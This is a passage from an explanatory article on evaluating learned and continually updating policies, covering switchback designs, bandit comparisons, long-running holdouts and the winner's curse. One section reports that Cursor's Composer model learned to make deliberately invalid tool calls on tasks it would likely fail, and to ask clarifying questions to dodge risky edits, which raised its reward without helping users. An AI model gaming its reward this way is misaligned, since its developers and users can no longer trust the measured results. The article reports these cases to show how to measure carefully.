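where s(t) is 1 for the learned policy and −1 for the baseline, and T is the number of periods. When k is zero, this is practically the ordinary difference between the averages. Suppose the learned policy wins a $20 booking that takes the last free car, so the next rider, who would also have paid $20, gets none. The ordinary comparison counts a gain of $20. With k = 1, the next rider's missing fare is part of the sum and the gain disappears.

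The name comes from calculus because, on average, the estimator gives the rate at which results would improve if the learned policy's share rose slightly above 50%, counting effects up to k periods ahead. Multiplying that rate by the full change in share, from 0% to 100%, gives the policy effect if the rate stays about the same over that range. The rate would change if, for example, the first half of the users took up all the spare drivers.

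A larger k captures more of the carryover but also adds more unrelated outcomes, and the variance can grow with (k + 1)². In a simulated system with 5,000 periods, the average error was 49% of the true effect at k = 0, 23% at k = 3, 47% at k = 10 and over 400% at k = 100. Johari and colleagues suggest starting at k = 0 and increasing it until the estimate changes little relative to its standard error.

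They also simulated an emergency department, using real arrival patterns over four weeks. Their rule chose k = 5, and the 95% intervals then contained the true effect 94.6% of the time, compared with 44% at k = 3 and 79% at k = 7. In a simulation of Manhattan taxi rides with two fare levels, ordinary switchback estimates had a large bias with blocks of 10, 20 or 30 minutes but did well with one-hour blocks. Adding the outcomes of the next two or three blocks brought the estimates close to the truth. A company that has already run a test with blocks that were too short could try this correction before running another. The evidence so far is from simulations, though, and the intervals can be wrong if much bias remains.

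### Random block lengths

Even with coin tosses, a fixed block length means that switches can happen only at set times. Hu removes this restriction by making the length of each run random. To choose how random, Hu splits the error of the estimate into two parts:

error = average over time of [u(t) × X(t) + v(t) × H(t)].

In the first part, which is about drift, u(t) is the average of what the two policies would achieve at time t, and X(t) records which of them has a clean period then. If the learned policy gets more of the clean periods when demand is high, it looks better than it is. In the second part, v(t) is half the policy effect at time t, and H(t) records whether the period is clean at all. If most of the clean periods fall when the policy helps more than usual, the estimate is again too high.

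Hu then uses frequency analysis, which breaks a pattern into regular cycles of different lengths. A schedule does badly when X(t) tends to repeat over the same cycle as demand, or H(t) over the same cycle as the policy effect. The aim is a schedule without a strong cycle of any length, since the company may not know which cycles affect its market.

The best simple rule switches policies rarely early in a run and more often later. If carryover lasts three hours, the rule has about a 13% chance of switching during the first three hours of a run. After that, the run lasts another three and a half hours on average. The few early switches waste some data, but they keep the schedule from becoming too regular.

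In long tests, this rule's worst-case squared error is at least 32% lower than that of coin tosses at fixed intervals. The squared error is inversely proportional to the length of the test, so a company could get the same guarantee in about two-thirds of the time. Random timing isn't enough by itself, since a rule with a constant chance of switching had a slightly worse guarantee than the coin tosses.

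In Hu's simulations, strict alternation had the lowest error for most demand cycles but failed badly when its switching period matched the cycle. This suggests using a mirrored schedule for known cycles and random run lengths for unknown ones. A mirrored schedule like Lyft's cancels the weekly pattern exactly, while random run lengths cancel it only on average. Random run lengths are more useful against cycles nobody has noticed, such as those caused by another team's experiment switching on a similar schedule.

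Wu, Wen and colleagues let a learned model choose the schedule during the test. They prove that, for a common class of estimators, the best choice at each moment in some markets depends on everything that has happened so far. Their model takes account of that history with a transformer, a neural network suited to long sequences. Its schedules gave more accurate estimates than existing designs on synthetic data, a public dispatch simulator and data from a ride-hailing company.

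### Several cities at once

A company that operates in many separate cities can switch them at different times, so that both policies are always in use somewhere. Drift that affects all the cities equally then cancels out, as in an ordinary A/B test. But cities differ greatly in size, and randomly assigning the largest city to the learned policy can distort the comparison for that period.

In *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments*, Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues at Stanford and Airbnb (2026) reduce this problem by redoing unbalanced assignments. At the start of each period, the software randomly assigns half of the cities to each policy and compares the two halves on their most recent results. If they differ too much, it discards the assignment and makes another. In the simulations, it accepted about one assignment in 100.

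With many cities and no carryover, using past results reduces the variance of the estimated effect by almost the share of the variation between cities that those results predict. If last week's bookings explain 75% of the variation between cities in this week's bookings, the standard error falls by about half. Achieving the same reduction without past results would take four times as many periods. The reduction is smaller when the policy has a large effect, because last week's results then partly reflect which policy each city had.

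Carryover requires a further step. Suppose it lasts one period and there are 40 cities, 20 on each policy. The software keeps ten cities in each group on the same policy and switches the other ten, again redrawing until the groups are similar. The estimate compares the ten cities that stayed on the learned policy with the ten that stayed on the baseline. In simulations based on the national incomes of 111 countries, this design gave the most accurate results when carryover lasted one period. When carryover could last longer, the bias grew and the advantage over plain random assignment faded.

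Missault and colleagues instead balance the schedule in advance. In their design for products in an online shop, half the products have the new policy on any day, and each product has it on half the days. They tested the design on 14 days of real sales, with an artificial effect of 0.2 added on the day a product had the new policy and another 0.2 on the day after. Comparing all the days gave an estimate 0.21 too low, so it missed the whole carryover effect. Using only the days on which a product had the same policy as the day before reduced the average error to about 0.01.

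With this second estimator, the balanced schedule failed to detect the effect in 7% of simulated tests. Choosing the policy for each product by an independent coin toss each day failed in 29%, and keeping each product on one policy throughout failed in 67%. The balanced design assumes that products don't affect one another, so a company testing prices would have to group close substitutes and switch them together.

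## Measuring a policy that keeps learning

Unlike a fixed policy, a policy that retrains every night changes during a test. Its behavior on day 30 depends on who visited on the previous 29 days, which offers it showed them and which of them happened to buy. If the shop could run October again with the same kinds of customers, it would end up with a somewhat different policy.

### One run is one sample

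Suppose the shop's policy learns from scratch. In four runs out of five, it works out which offer suits which customers and converts 12.0% of visitors, against 11.5% for the baseline. In the fifth, a few unlucky days at the start turn it permanently against the better offer for new customers, and it converts only 11.0%. The average effect over many runs is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.3 points.

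The shop sees only one run. If it is a good one, an A/B test with 100,000 visitors per policy gives an interval of about 0.2 to 0.8 points for the gain. This is good evidence that the deployed run beat the baseline, but weak evidence that the algorithm would do so again, because its average gain across runs is 0.3 points and one run in five loses to the baseline. More visitors would only narrow the interval around this run's gain of 0.5 points.

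*Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Meng, Chen and Gao, 2026) explains that running a learning algorithm on T users produces one sample of its total reward, because each decision depends on all the earlier ones. To estimate the algorithm's average effect, the shop has to restart it several times, giving each run its own visitors and memory. In the example, ten restarts would estimate that effect to within about 0.3 points either way and, at 200,000 visitors per test, would take 2 million visitors.

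The usual variance formulas omit variation between runs, as Si's tests of identical policies showed. *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (2026) discusses earlier work on algorithms that pool data across people. That work found that the standard variance estimate can be too small because the policy is itself estimated from the data, and it added a term to account for this extra uncertainty.

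The decision determines which claim matters. A shop that will leave its current policy running needs the claim about this run, but one that plans to start the same algorithm afresh in another country needs the claim about the algorithm.

### Reusing results between two runs

Restarts are expensive, and comparing two learning algorithms with separate users takes 2T interactions for every pair of runs. Meng and colleagues propose a cheaper design, which they call artificial replay:

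1. Run the first policy on T users and record each action and its reward.
2. Start the second policy with an empty memory. When it chooses an action, look for an unused record of the same action from the first run.
3. If there is one, give the second policy the earliest such reward. If there is none, try the action on a new user.

For example, let each policy make 10,000 decisions about which of the shop's two offers to show, ignoring differences between customers:

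| | First policy | Second policy | Reused results | Extra visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free delivery | 7,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% off | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

The comparison needs 11,000 visitors instead of 20,000. In general, it needs at most T visitors, plus one for each time either policy picks an inferior action. Good learning algorithms do this less and less often, so the extra visitors become negligible relative to T as T grows.

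The second policy still receives a result for an offer only after choosing that offer, so it learns what it would have learned alone. This avoids symbiosis bias, and Meng and colleagues prove that the estimated difference between the algorithms is unbiased. The estimate is also less noisy than one from separate runs, where one algorithm may by chance get customers who respond better. Both algorithms eventually choose the best action almost every time, so with replay they get mostly the same results and these chance differences cancel. If the number of inferior choices doesn't vary too much between runs, the variance of the estimated difference grows more slowly than T, whereas with separate runs it grows in proportion to T.

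In a simulation with five actions and 10,000 decisions per policy, replay needed an average of 10,093 interactions, compared with 20,000 for separate runs. Both policies used a common method that picks the action with the highest plausible average reward, and they differed only in how much they explored. Ten repetitions with replay were enough to tell which policy was better at 99% confidence, but ten pairs of separate runs were not. Replay saves somewhat fewer interactions if a policy never stops exploring. When one of the policies chose actions at random a tenth of the time, replay needed about 1.09T interactions, where T is the number of decisions per policy.

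The proof assumes that each action's rewards keep the same distribution, which is a serious restriction in a live shop. Suppose the first policy runs in October and the second in November, when every offer converts 2 percentage points better. In the table, the second policy's 1,000 extra visitors place about 20 more orders than they would have in October. Over 10,000 decisions, that is 0.2 points, or two-fifths of the half-point effect in the running example. The good November results could also cause the policy to rank the offers incorrectly.

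Shortening the gap between the runs would reduce this error. A more serious problem is that a policy might be worth having because it adapts when customers change, and replaying October's results would mostly hide that advantage. The design also needs to match both actions and circumstances, and exact matches are rare when there are dozens of facts about each customer. Meng and colleagues suggest grouping similar customers, which would save data but introduce some bias, and they leave the details open.

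### Checking whether the learning was luck

A team that can't run restarts can simulate them. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) does this for a later trial of the HeartSteps walking prompts, in which a learning algorithm decided five times a day whether to send each person a prompt. The algorithm learned separately for each of 91 people with high blood pressure. Whenever a person was available, it estimated the advantage of sending a prompt and set the probability of sending one between 20% and 80%, with higher probabilities for higher estimates.

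For some people, the estimates soon settled on one side of zero. This could reflect successful personalisation or luck, because a few well-timed prompts can raise the estimate, and a random learning process will produce some striking patterns among 91 people.

Ghosh and colleagues called a pattern "interesting" if the algorithm favoured the same choice at least 90% of the time. Of the 63 people with enough data, 18 showed such a pattern. The researchers then fitted a model of each person's step counts, removed any effect of the prompts, and reran the algorithm 500 times in this simulation. They kept each person's real circumstances and left the variation that the model could not explain in its original order, so any drift in walking habits remained.

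About 20% of the simulated trials had a more extreme count than the real one, so by that measure the apparent personalisation could easily have been chance. But in the real trial, the algorithm favoured sending prompts for 17 of the 18 people and not sending them for one, while every simulated trial had fewer than 17 people in the first group and more than one in the second. This suggests that the algorithm had learned something real about the benefit of prompts. Taken one at a time, 13 of the 18 patterns were unlikely to be chance, and the other five could have been.

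The separate counts are persuasive, though the researchers describe the whole analysis as exploratory and added this split to refine the first result. It is also unclear whether the results for those 17 people are evidence that learning helped. If prompts nearly always help a person, a fixed rule that always sends them would work about as well as a learned policy.

A second analysis, closer to what most people mean by personalisation, checked whether the algorithm consistently distinguished between different circumstances for the same person. For 39 of 60 people, the estimated benefit of a prompt depended on whether their recent walking at that time of day had been unusually variable. None of the simulations where this variability made no difference produced as many. Location also passed this test, although only 12 people had enough data. Engagement with the app did not, although the trial's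 designers had expected it to be useful. Only four of 43 people showed such a pattern, fewer than in the simulations where engagement made no difference.

The shop could run the same kind of check on its own policy by simulating Octobers in which the two offers work equally well. This would help it judge whether the policy had learned a real difference between customers, but it wouldn't measure how many extra orders that difference brought in. HeartSteps likewise needed a comparison of step counts, in addition to this analysis of the algorithm's estimates, to establish how much the learning helped.

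### When the baseline gets worse

Even a perfectly randomised comparison can give a misleading impression of progress. Suppose the shop runs three groups for six months, and the scores are orders per 100 visitors:

| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 10 | 8 |
| Frozen snapshot from month 1 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Updating policy | 11 | 10 |

If the shop compared only the baseline and the updating policy, it would see the policy's advantage double from 1 point to 2, even though the policy's own result fell from 11 to 10. The baseline's result fell further, from 10 to 8, perhaps because a rule written for last year's customers no longer suited this year's. A manager who looked only at the gap might mistakenly conclude that the policy had become better at selling.

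Both monthly estimates are correct. The policy really was worth 2 points in month 6, compared with the old rule. The third group separates that advantage into two parts:

updating − baseline = (updating − snapshot) + (snapshot − baseline)

10 − 8 = (10 − 8.5) + (8.5 − 8) = 1.5 + 0.5.

Continued learning accounts for 1.5 points of the 2-point advantage over the baseline. The other 0.5 comes from what the policy had learned by month 1, and this part has halved. So the shop has good reason to keep paying for daily retraining, even though the retraining has only slowed a decline. If the snapshot had also scored 10 in month 6, the advantage would still have been 2 points, but the shop could have stopped the retraining.

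The fixed baseline may also be too weak a comparison by month 6. Without the learned policy, the shop would probably have rewritten a rule that was losing a fifth of its orders. If a revised rule would have scored 9, the learned policy is worth 1 point more than what the shop would otherwise be doing. The shop could let staff revise the baseline for one group, but it should disclose this when it reports the result.

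A three-group test randomly assigns users to the baseline, the snapshot or the updating policy and keeps them there for months. With 100,000 visitors split evenly in month 6, the intervals would be about 1.1 to 1.9 points for the effect of continued learning and 0.1 to 0.9 points for the effect of the original fit. The effect of continued learning is much harder to detect early on, when the snapshot is still nearly up to date. If daily learning adds 0.1 points to a conversion rate of 11.9%, the shop needs about 1.65 million visitors in each of the snapshot and updating groups for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

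The team has to decide which parts of the snapshot to freeze. The snapshot should still receive current information about each customer, such as yesterday's purchases, because a fixed policy would have that too. But shared popularity scores can pass some of the new learning to the snapshot, just as they can to a fixed rule. Experimental offers serve no purpose in the snapshot's group, since a frozen policy never learns from the results. Turning them off there makes the comparison a fair test of whether the gains from continued learning outweigh the losses from its experiments.

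Changes in the company's goals can also distort the comparison. Behdin and colleagues list such changes among the reasons a policy goes out of date after deployment. If the shop starts to count profit instead of orders in month 4, the updating policy can adjust, while the snapshot is still optimized for orders. The snapshot would then look worse even if customers had not changed. One solution is to take a new snapshot on the day the goal changes.

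### How quickly a news policy went out of date

An early measurement of staleness comes from Microsoft's Decision Service, a system for choosing actions from live feedback. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe its use on the MSN homepage, where it ordered news stories using readers' locations and, for those who had logged in, their age and past clicks. The system sent an updated model to the website every five minutes. To see what this was worth, the team trained a policy on one day's data and scored it on the next two days without updating it:

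| | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the same day | 100% | 100% |
| Policy trained on day 1 | 73% | 46% |

The figures are click rates relative to the fresh policy's, so the policy's click rate was about 25% lower after one day without training and more than 50% lower after two.

The team estimated these results from logged decisions, weighting each by the inverse of its probability, rather than running a live three-group test. The estimates cover one sequence of three days. The comparison probably also overstates the fresh policy's performance, because that policy learned from the same day the team scored it on, while a live policy has seen little of the day's news early in the morning. News is also an extreme case because the stories change overnight, whereas the example shop has the same two offers every day.

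The baseline was also unusual in that it didn't age as a fixed rule would. MSN's editors chose and ranked the stories by hand, so they could respond to the news. In a separate replay of one day's data, the learned policy finished 42% ahead of the editors. If the fresh policies on days 2 and 3 had the same advantage, the day-old policy would have been only about 4% ahead of the editors (1.42 × 0.73 = 1.04), and the two-day-old policy about 35% behind (1.42 × 0.46 = 0.65). This calculation is rough because it combines different days, but it suggests that nearly all of the system's advantage depended on continued learning.

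The live evidence comes from a two-week A/B test, in which the updating policy increased clicks by more than 25% in one part of the page and by 5.3% in a second, busier part. The daily gain over the editors ranged from 18% to 55%. These daily results are better evidence about the algorithm than a single long run would be, because the team reset the learning rate each day. The learning rate controls how strongly new data change a policy, and in many algorithms it falls over time. Each reset made the policy relearn quickly from that day's clicks. However, the days were not fully independent runs, because a reset does not erase what the policy has already learned.

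### Facebook's notifications

The gap at Facebook mentioned earlier, which grew during the test, looks like direct evidence of continued learning. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the system behind it. For each possible push notification, the policy estimated the long-term value of sending it and of dropping it, then sent it if the difference was large enough. The control was an older machine-learning system that predicted clicks and other interactions, not a handwritten rule.

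The new policy first trained on another system's decisions. Such data contain few examples of some choices, so a policy can greatly overestimate how good those choices are. Daily retraining on its own choices could have corrected such mistakes, which would explain why the policy started level with the control and then overtook it.

Gauci and colleagues also adjusted the threshold for sending so that the policy sent roughly the same share of notifications as the old system. This makes it less likely that the policy did better merely because it sent more.

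But a fixed policy could also have produced a growing gap. The policy was trained to increase long-term activity, and useful notifications might take several days to bring people back. In that case, even the first day's version would have started level with the control and then moved ahead. The control might also have got worse over the same days. A third group using a frozen copy of the policy from day 1 would have separated these explanations, because its results would also have risen if the benefits were merely delayed. Gauci and colleagues' explanation is plausible, and they report seeing improvements from such retraining in practice, but the published comparison has only two groups.

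### A language model updated every few hours

Some companies now apply the same approach to language models. In March 2026, the software company Cursor described how it updates Composer, a model that writes and edits code. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) from users' interactions with the current version. It turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and checks it on a set of test tasks before release. Each cycle takes about five hours.

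Cursor measured the gain with an A/B test. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. They give no duration, sample size or confidence intervals, and don't specify which version the control group used. The test measured the effect of continued learning only if the control group used a frozen copy of Composer from before the updates, rather than a version that was itself receiving updates.

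The outcome is also hard to choose, because a model that learns from live rewards can raise its score without helping anyone. Composer learned to make deliberately invalid requests to its software tools on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid requests instead of penalising them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

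The second habit could have distorted an A/B test. Suppose a model makes 100 edits and users keep 80. It then learns to avoid the 20 riskiest edits, ten of which users would have kept. Users now keep 70 of 80 edits, so the share they keep rises from 80% to 87.5% while the number of useful edits falls. A test of a policy that keeps learning therefore needs to measure at least one outcome that the policy isn't trained on, such as whether users finish their tasks.

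Cursor's earlier results for Tab, its code-completion tool, need similar care. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. Under this rule, a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), if users made the same number of requests. Most of the improvement was a reduction in unwanted suggestions, which may be valuable in itself. The post describes no randomised comparison, so some of the change could have come from different users or different code.

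## Long-running holdouts and reversed tests

Some effects take months to appear, and few companies will keep most of their customers on a worse policy for that long. The usual compromise is a holdout, in which the company launches the learned policy but keeps a small random group of customers on the baseline. Both groups visit over the same weeks, so the comparison is as well protected against drift as an A/B test with a constant traffic split.

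### Who stays on the baseline

The example shop could use a fixed formula to turn each customer's account ID into a number from 0 to 99, and keep everyone numbered 0 to 4 on the baseline. The formula gives a customer the same number at every visit, so nobody changes groups. It also gives new customers a number, so the holdout keeps resembling the whole audience.

The group has to be large because it must reveal small differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in a conversion rate r, when a share h of customers is in the holdout, the shop needs

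total customers = (1.96 + 0.84)² × r(1 − r) / [h(1 − h) × d²].

Suppose 10% of customers buy in a given month, and the shop wants to detect a 1% relative change, which is 0.1 percentage points. If an order is worth $50 and the learned policy really does add 0.1 points, the figures are:

| Share held out | Customers held out | All customers | Revenue lost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,411,000 | 2.8 million | $71,000 |
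| 5% | 743,000 | 14.9 million | $37,000 |
| 1% | 713,000 | 71.3 million | $36,000 |

A small holdout needs at least 700,000 people whatever its share of the total, because nearly all of the noise comes from the smaller group. A 5% holdout loses about 0.05% of revenue, or $223,000 over six months. Detecting an effect half as large takes a holdout four times the size, and each member costs half as much, so the total loss doubles.

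*What is a Holdout Group?*, a page from Spotify's experimentation business, puts the typical holdout at 1–5% of users. Its example is 2% of 10 million monthly users, or 200,000 people. With a 10% conversion rate, that is enough people to detect a relative change of about 1.9%. At the same conversion rate, a shop with 200,000 visitors a month and a 5% holdout would need about three months to detect a gain of half a percentage point, even if different people came every month.

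### Effects that take months

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

The size of an effect is less stable. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. A two-week test would have led to the right decision but a forecast almost three times the long-run gain. Effects can also grow. In a test of advertising on the radio service Pandora, some were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Participants from social media companies said that changes to content ranking take about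 a month to produce half of their long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test would capture less than 30% of it.

Effects sometimes reverse over time, especially when a change affects the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality signals from its post ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. In another Facebook test, users who got only the most relevant notifications spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

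Sigerson and colleagues caution that long tests are a selective sample because teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large. Participants also suspected that published work overrepresents reversals because they make better stories.

### Separating adaptation from the calendar

If the gap between the holdout and everyone else shrinks over six months, customers may have adapted to the policy, or the policy may work less well at that time of year. Google's search-advertising team faced this problem when it studied how people learn to ignore ads or notice them again. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that seasons and system updates changed an ad policy's direct effect by more than the adaptation they wanted to measure. They found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, so they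 changed the experiment.

Their first solution was a "post-period", in which both groups get the same version of the page after months of different treatment. Any remaining difference must come from what the groups saw earlier. But this method gives no results until the treatment ends.

The second solution adds a group that gets the new policy for one day only. Every day, the software draws this group afresh from a large pool of browsers that almost always get the old policy. Google identified browsers by their cookies, small files that a website stores on a visitor's device. Applied to the shop, the results in the third month might be:

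| Group | Policy today | Policy before today | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Baseline | Baseline | 10.0% |
| One-day group | Learned | Baseline | 10.8% |
| Long-term group | Learned | Learned | 10.5% |

The direct effect of the learned policy is 10.8 − 10.0 = 0.8 points. The effect of adaptation is 10.5 − 10.8 = −0.3 points, perhaps because customers have learned to wait for a discount. The total effect is 0.5 points. If the Christmas season raises the direct effect to 1.2 points, it raises it in both groups that get the learned policy that day, so the estimate of adaptation stays at −0.3 points.

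Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve close to

adaptation after t days = final adaptation × (1 − e^(−kt)),

with the same learning rate k for all ten. The direction depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, as Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term*. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although a short test could easily have favoured more ads.

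The design suits a policy that keeps updating, because both groups get the same current version and its continued learning cancels out. Personalisation is harder to handle. If the shop's policy uses each customer's past responses to its own offers, it has more data on the long-term group than on people it serves for one day. The −0.3 would then combine the customers' adaptation with the effect of that extra data.

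### Why the gains from winning tests add up to too much

Companies often add up the results of every test that led to a launch and report the sum as the year's improvement. Even if every test was sound, the sum is usually too high, an error statisticians call the winner's curse. It happens because teams launch the changes with the best results, and some of those results are good partly by luck.

The size of the error follows from the normal distribution. Let a be a change's true effect, σ the standard error of its test and c the lowest estimate that leads to a launch. On average, each test the team runs adds

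σ × φ((c − a)/σ)

to the overstatement, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Suppose a team runs 100 tests, each with a true effect of 0.1 points and a standard error of 0.1, and launches every change whose estimate is above 0.196. It launches about 17 changes, which together are worth 1.7 points. The overstatement is 100 × 0.1 × φ(0.96), or 2.5 points, so the team reports a gain of 4.2. A holdout that received none of the changes would give an estimate centred on 1.7, provided the effects simply add up, because nobody used its results to choose the launches.

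Minyong Lee and Milan Shen of Airbnb published a correction for such totals in 2018. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) that the method substitutes estimates for the unknown true effects and uses resampling to get a confidence interval. It corrects the total but not the individual results. Kessler warns in the Amazon paper *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024) that uncorrected totals can also distort how a company divides money between teams.

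To correct individual results, analysts can shrink each one towards zero:

corrected effect = estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ is the typical size of true effects in past tests. If true effects are usually about as large as the noise, this halves the estimate. The method that Mudd and colleagues developed at Meta shrinks unusually large estimates less, since those are more likely to be real. An earlier version of the paper, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), checked it on 167 real experiments that Meta had run twice. The average error was 21% lower than with uncorrected estimates.

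The gap between the sum and the holdout can come from launches interfering with one another, as well as from the winner's curse. Spotify says its holdouts have revealed changes that each did well in their own tests but made things worse in combination, a problem that shrinking the individual results would not reveal.

### Putting a few users back

A company that launched without a holdout can still run a reversed test, also called a back-test, by returning a small random group to the baseline for a while and comparing them with everyone else.

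A reversed test measures something slightly different from a holdout, because the people in it have already used the learned policy. In the example with the one-day group, a holdout would show the total effect of 0.5 points. A reversed test would start at about 0.8, since both groups have learned to wait for discounts and only the direct effect separates them. The estimate would then move towards 0.5 as the customers put back on the old policy lost the habit. A reversed test also leaves out anyone who has already stopped coming because of the learned policy.

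*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes two tests of a learned bidding policy at Meta. The team started with the company's existing bidding rule, a formula with about two dozen adjustable numbers. To collect training data, they added small random changes to its bids on a small part of the traffic for two weeks, which lowered performance there by about 0.5%. They then used records from about 200,000 week-long ad campaigns to find better values for the numbers. The neural networks used in training were not part of the live system, and the new values stayed fixed after launch.

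The first test, before launch, compared the new values with the old rule as the control. The second, after launch, used the learned policy as the control and tested the old rule against it. In these one-week tests, mentioned earlier, the learned policy gained 0.17% and then 0.16%, each over about 50 billion ad impressions.

The second result is more valuable because it came after the launch decision. The first helped to decide the launch, so the winner's curse could have inflated it. Together they make a real gain very likely, but they are weaker evidence that the gain was stable. Although the two figures are nearly identical, the 95% interval for the change between them, treating the tests as independent, runs from about −0.18 to +0.16 percentage points, so the effect could have fallen or risen considerably.

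Both tests could also share a bias. Ad campaigns compete in the same auctions, so if the learned policy gained partly by outbidding campaigns on the old rule, both tests would count those gains. Korenkevych and colleagues don't report the traffic split or say whether they randomised users or campaigns, so it is hard to judge whether this happened.

### Customers who leave or lose their identity

The membership of a holdout changes more the longer it runs. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, lists unstable cookies and survivorship bias among the main dangers.

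Suppose the shop starts with 100,000 customers in each group. Half are regulars, of whom 16% buy in a month, and half are occasional customers, of whom 4% buy. Each group then places 10,000 orders a month, a conversion rate of 10%. The learned policy's only effect is to annoy 20,000 of its group's occasional customers so much that they never return. That group now places 9,200 orders from 80,000 visitors, so its conversion rate has risen to 11.5% even though its orders have fallen by 8%.

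The remedy is to divide by everyone assigned, counting those who left as zeros. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, extend this into the future by multiplying an active user's expected value on each day by the chance that the user is still active, then adding up the days. Using click records from 41,768 users, they simulated a feature that attracted extra clicks at first but drove people away. The long-run effect per active user was close to zero, but the effect on total remaining value was clearly negative. Their method extrapolates from two weeks of data, so the result depends on the curve shapes they assume. A six-month holdout needs less extrapolation.

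Lost identifiers cause a different error. A customer who clears their cookies looks new, so the software randomly reassigns them. This doesn't bias the measured direct effect, because each person gets one policy at a time. But reassigned customers in both groups have the same mix of past experience, so they show no difference in adaptation. If 40% of the shop's customers have been reassigned, the measured adaptation is −0.18 points instead of −0.3, and the total effect appears to be 0.62 instead of 0.5.

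Assigning people by account instead of by browser avoids most of this problem. Where that is impossible, analysts can repeat the analysis using only identifiers that existed before the test. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) did so for an experiment that kept users in the same group for 78 days. Because people who keep their cookies may differ from those who delete them, the repeated analysis works better as a check on the main result than as a replacement for it.

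### Keeping the baseline separate and in working order

As in an A/B test, the learned policy can affect holdout customers through shared stock or popularity counts. If customers who get the learned policy buy up the best products, the holdout measures how the baseline does in a shop mostly run by the learned policy. The shop could calculate the baseline's popularity counts from holdout customers alone, but to address shared stock it would have to hold out whole regions, which leaves far fewer units to compare.

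Holdout members can also affect everyone else. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) deals with features that work on a connection between two people, such as a new kind of message. The feature is off whenever either person belongs to the holdout. If the holdout has a share f of users and a test includes a share p of them, being in the test's treatment group switches the feature on for an extra

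(1 − f)(1 − p/2)

of a user's connections. With a 10% holdout and a very small test, that is 90%. If the benefit is proportional to the number of connections, a measured gain of 0.45 points implies 0.5 with no holdout, so the analyst divides by 0.9.

Neglect is a more ordinary problem. After launch, hardly anyone at the company sees the baseline, so a broken page there could go unnoticed for weeks and make the learned policy look better than it is. Spotify notes that most organisations give holdout users bug fixes and legally required changes. To isolate the effect of one learned policy, the shop should also give the holdout every other improvement, including the faster checkout and the new search page. If the holdout gets none of them, the comparison measures the effect of the whole year's work. Engineers also need to test the baseline with each release, and Sigerson and colleagues say that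 this kind of burden leads companies to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes.

### When to end a holdout

Rotating the holdout group limits how long any one person gets the older service. *Don't be a Holdout holdout*, published by Statsig, which sells testing software, describes how Facebook does this. Most teams on the main app withhold their launches from 1–5% of users for six months, measure the combined effect, then release the group and choose another.

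The new group starts with the current product, including last season's launches. If the shop rotated its holdout this way in April, the comparison would no longer measure a policy launched in October. To keep measuring it, the shop would have to put the new members back on the baseline, which is a reversed test. Their behavior in the first weeks would still reflect habits formed under the learned policy. A six-month holdout would also have been too short to find the decline that Facebook saw after two years.

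Withholding a service is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether it is better. A shop that gives 5% of its customers a slightly less suitable offer does little harm. Patients could die if a hospital withholds an effective alert, so the hospital should stop withholding it once the evidence of benefit is convincing, even if the size of the benefit is still uncertain. The Facebook test of quality signals falls between these cases, since it exposed people to more clickbait for two years but revealed a harm that was not visible in the one-month figures.

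A company should therefore decide in advance when the holdout will end and what result would end it sooner. It can also shrink the group if the effect turns out to be large. With the 743,000-person holdout in the earlier calculation, the company would lose about 3,700 orders a month if the true gain were 0.5 points instead of 0.1, and about 30,000 people would have been enough to detect that gain.

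## Estimating the baseline from logged decisions

A holdout loses the shop orders every month, and someone has to maintain the old rule. The shop may be able to do without one if its learned policy chooses offers partly at random. Some of October's visitors will then have seen the offer the baseline would have shown them, and their purchases are evidence of how the baseline would have done that month. This method, called off-policy evaluation, estimates how one policy would have performed from decisions logged under another. The estimate and the learned policy's results come from the same visitors and weeks, so neither the season nor a shift in audience can explain a gap between them.

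Those visitors are a biased sample, though, because the learned policy shows free delivery mostly to people it predicts will like it. A plain average of their purchases would overstate the baseline, so the analyst has to reweight the visitors.

### The inverse-propensity estimator

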